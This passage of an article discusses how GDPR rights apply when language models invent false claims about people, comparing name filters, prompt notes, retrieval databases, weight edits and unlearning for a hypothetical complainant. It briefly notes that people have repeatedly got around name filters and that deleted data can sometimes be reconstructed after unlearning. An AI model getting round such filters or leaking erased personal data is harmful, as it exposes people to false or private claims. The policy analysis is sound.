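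They concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no presence online, for whom the model has only general patterns to go on. It is also uncertain whether an entirely invented claim is personal data at all. In October 2026, Meyerdierks and Jansen argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the claim appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen appeared factual and included his real name and hometown.

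France's regulator, the CNIL, takes a broader view than Hamburg. According to the National Law Review, it holds that people's rights cover the model as well as the training data, unless the model is anonymous. But *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* explains that if a false statement comes from a database connected to the model, the request should go to whoever added the database. Bernklau might therefore have to show whether Copilot's claims came from the weights or from the web pages it retrieved, and he has no way to do that.

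### What a company can say it is unable to do

OpenAI rejected blocking everything about Max Schrems, which it saw as its only option, but it did apply such a block for Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate. Binns and Edwards report that ChatGPT had been telling people Hanff was dead, and that OpenAI responded to his erasure request with what he described as a filter on his name. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete the models altogether, which it apparently did not do.

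Graßhoff and colleagues agree that a filter doesn't rectify anything in the model, and they see little role for filters except as an emergency measure when everything else would be disproportionate. People have repeatedly found ways around them. The paper describes retraining from scratch on corrected data as the method that most clearly complies with the law. But retraining is very expensive, and the CNIL accepts that cost can justify refusing a request for erasure. The cheaper alternative is to make the model unlearn the old data and then teach it the new, but unlearning can damage the model's other abilities. Someone who compares the model's answers before and after unlearning can also sometimes reconstruct the deleted data, which in Berg's case could include the accusation.

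The company first has to establish what the model contains about the person. Graßhoff and colleagues stress that the training data can't settle this, since a model may fail to learn something in the data and may invent something that was never there. The CNIL doubts that companies can generally identify a particular person within a model today. Under the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to do so may refuse the request, which Graßhoff and colleagues call a dangerous loophole. But Berg can point to the exact questions that produce the false answers. A company can test those questions, and others whose answers depend on them, without finding every trace of her in the weights.

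No regulator has yet settled the matter in noyb's cases. Italy's regulator did fine OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

### Which remedy fixes which question

The remedies fail on different questions. The table gives the most likely results for Berg based on the experiments, though nobody has tested all four remedies on the same person. The filter blocks any question or answer that contains her name. The note is a sentence in every prompt stating that she was born in 1971 and appeared at the trial only as a witness. The third remedy stores the same sentence in a database that the assistant searches. The fourth edits the model's weights in the way AlphaEdit does, with the edits stored under her name.

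| Question | Filter | Note in every prompt | Searchable database | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was Anna Berg born? | No answer | Right | Right if the search finds the note | Right |
| How old is Anna Berg? | No answer | Probably right | Probably right if the search finds it | Often wrong, but better with written steps |
| In what year was her brother's sister born? (naming only him) | Possibly still 1961 | Probably right | Search may miss it | Usually wrong |
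| Whom did the court convict of fraud? | Can't name her | Probably leaves her out | Depends on a match with the trial | May still name her |
| Would the auditor who gave evidence at the trial make a good treasurer? | No protection | Probably fairer advice | Search may miss it | Little or no change |
| What is Anna Berg's profession? | No answer | Right | Right | Usually right |
| The same questions, put to a copy of the model without the company's additions | Old answers | Old answers | Old answers | Same as above, if someone made the copy after the edit |

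The note does best in nearly every row, but a company with enough complaints can't put a sentence about every complainant into every prompt. It has to keep the corrections in a database and search for the relevant ones. A better search could close some of the gap between this method and the note by working out who "her brother's sister" is before looking for corrections, as MeLLo does when it splits a question into parts.

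The results on RippleEdits contradict Binns and Edwards's claim that a weight edit holds up under different phrasings, at least when the edit is stored under a name and the question uses a description instead. Their example is a model edited to move the Eiffel Tower, which they write would also give the new location for "the famous 300m wrought-iron lattice tower". Plain fine-tuning did much better on questions that use descriptions in Shi's tests, but it also damaged facts about other people.

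Binns and Edwards suggest combining several remedies and keeping filters as a last resort, which fits the table. A weight edit still works when search is turned off, and a retrieved note can supply the consequences that the edit misses. The filter helps Berg least, because it also hides true information about her.

### Accuracy about everyone else

A company that has corrected Berg's record can't use the usual tests to show that its model has become more truthful. Those tests require answers about unrelated facts to stay the same, so if the model also wrongly calls one of Berg's colleagues a fraudster, a successful edit leaves that accusation in place.

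An edit could even score worse for making the model more careful. Suppose that correcting Berg's record also stopped the model from inventing convictions for other trial witnesses. A tester who only compared answers before and after the edit would count those changes as damage. The usual measures of specificity can show that an edit did no harm elsewhere, but they aren't designed to detect improvements.

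Notes and databases are also narrow, because they contain only the corrections somebody has requested. People who never learn what a model says about them won't request one. To find out whether a model has become more honest in general, a tester would have to ask it about people whose records nobody has corrected, including people it knows nothing about, and count the false claims before and after the corrections were added.

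Binns and Edwards see this as a limit of the law too, because rectification and libel claims protect the person who brings them and were not designed to keep public information accurate. They propose giving developers, and the companies that use their models, a separate public duty to take reasonable care not to spread invented claims. That duty would apply whether or not anyone had complained.
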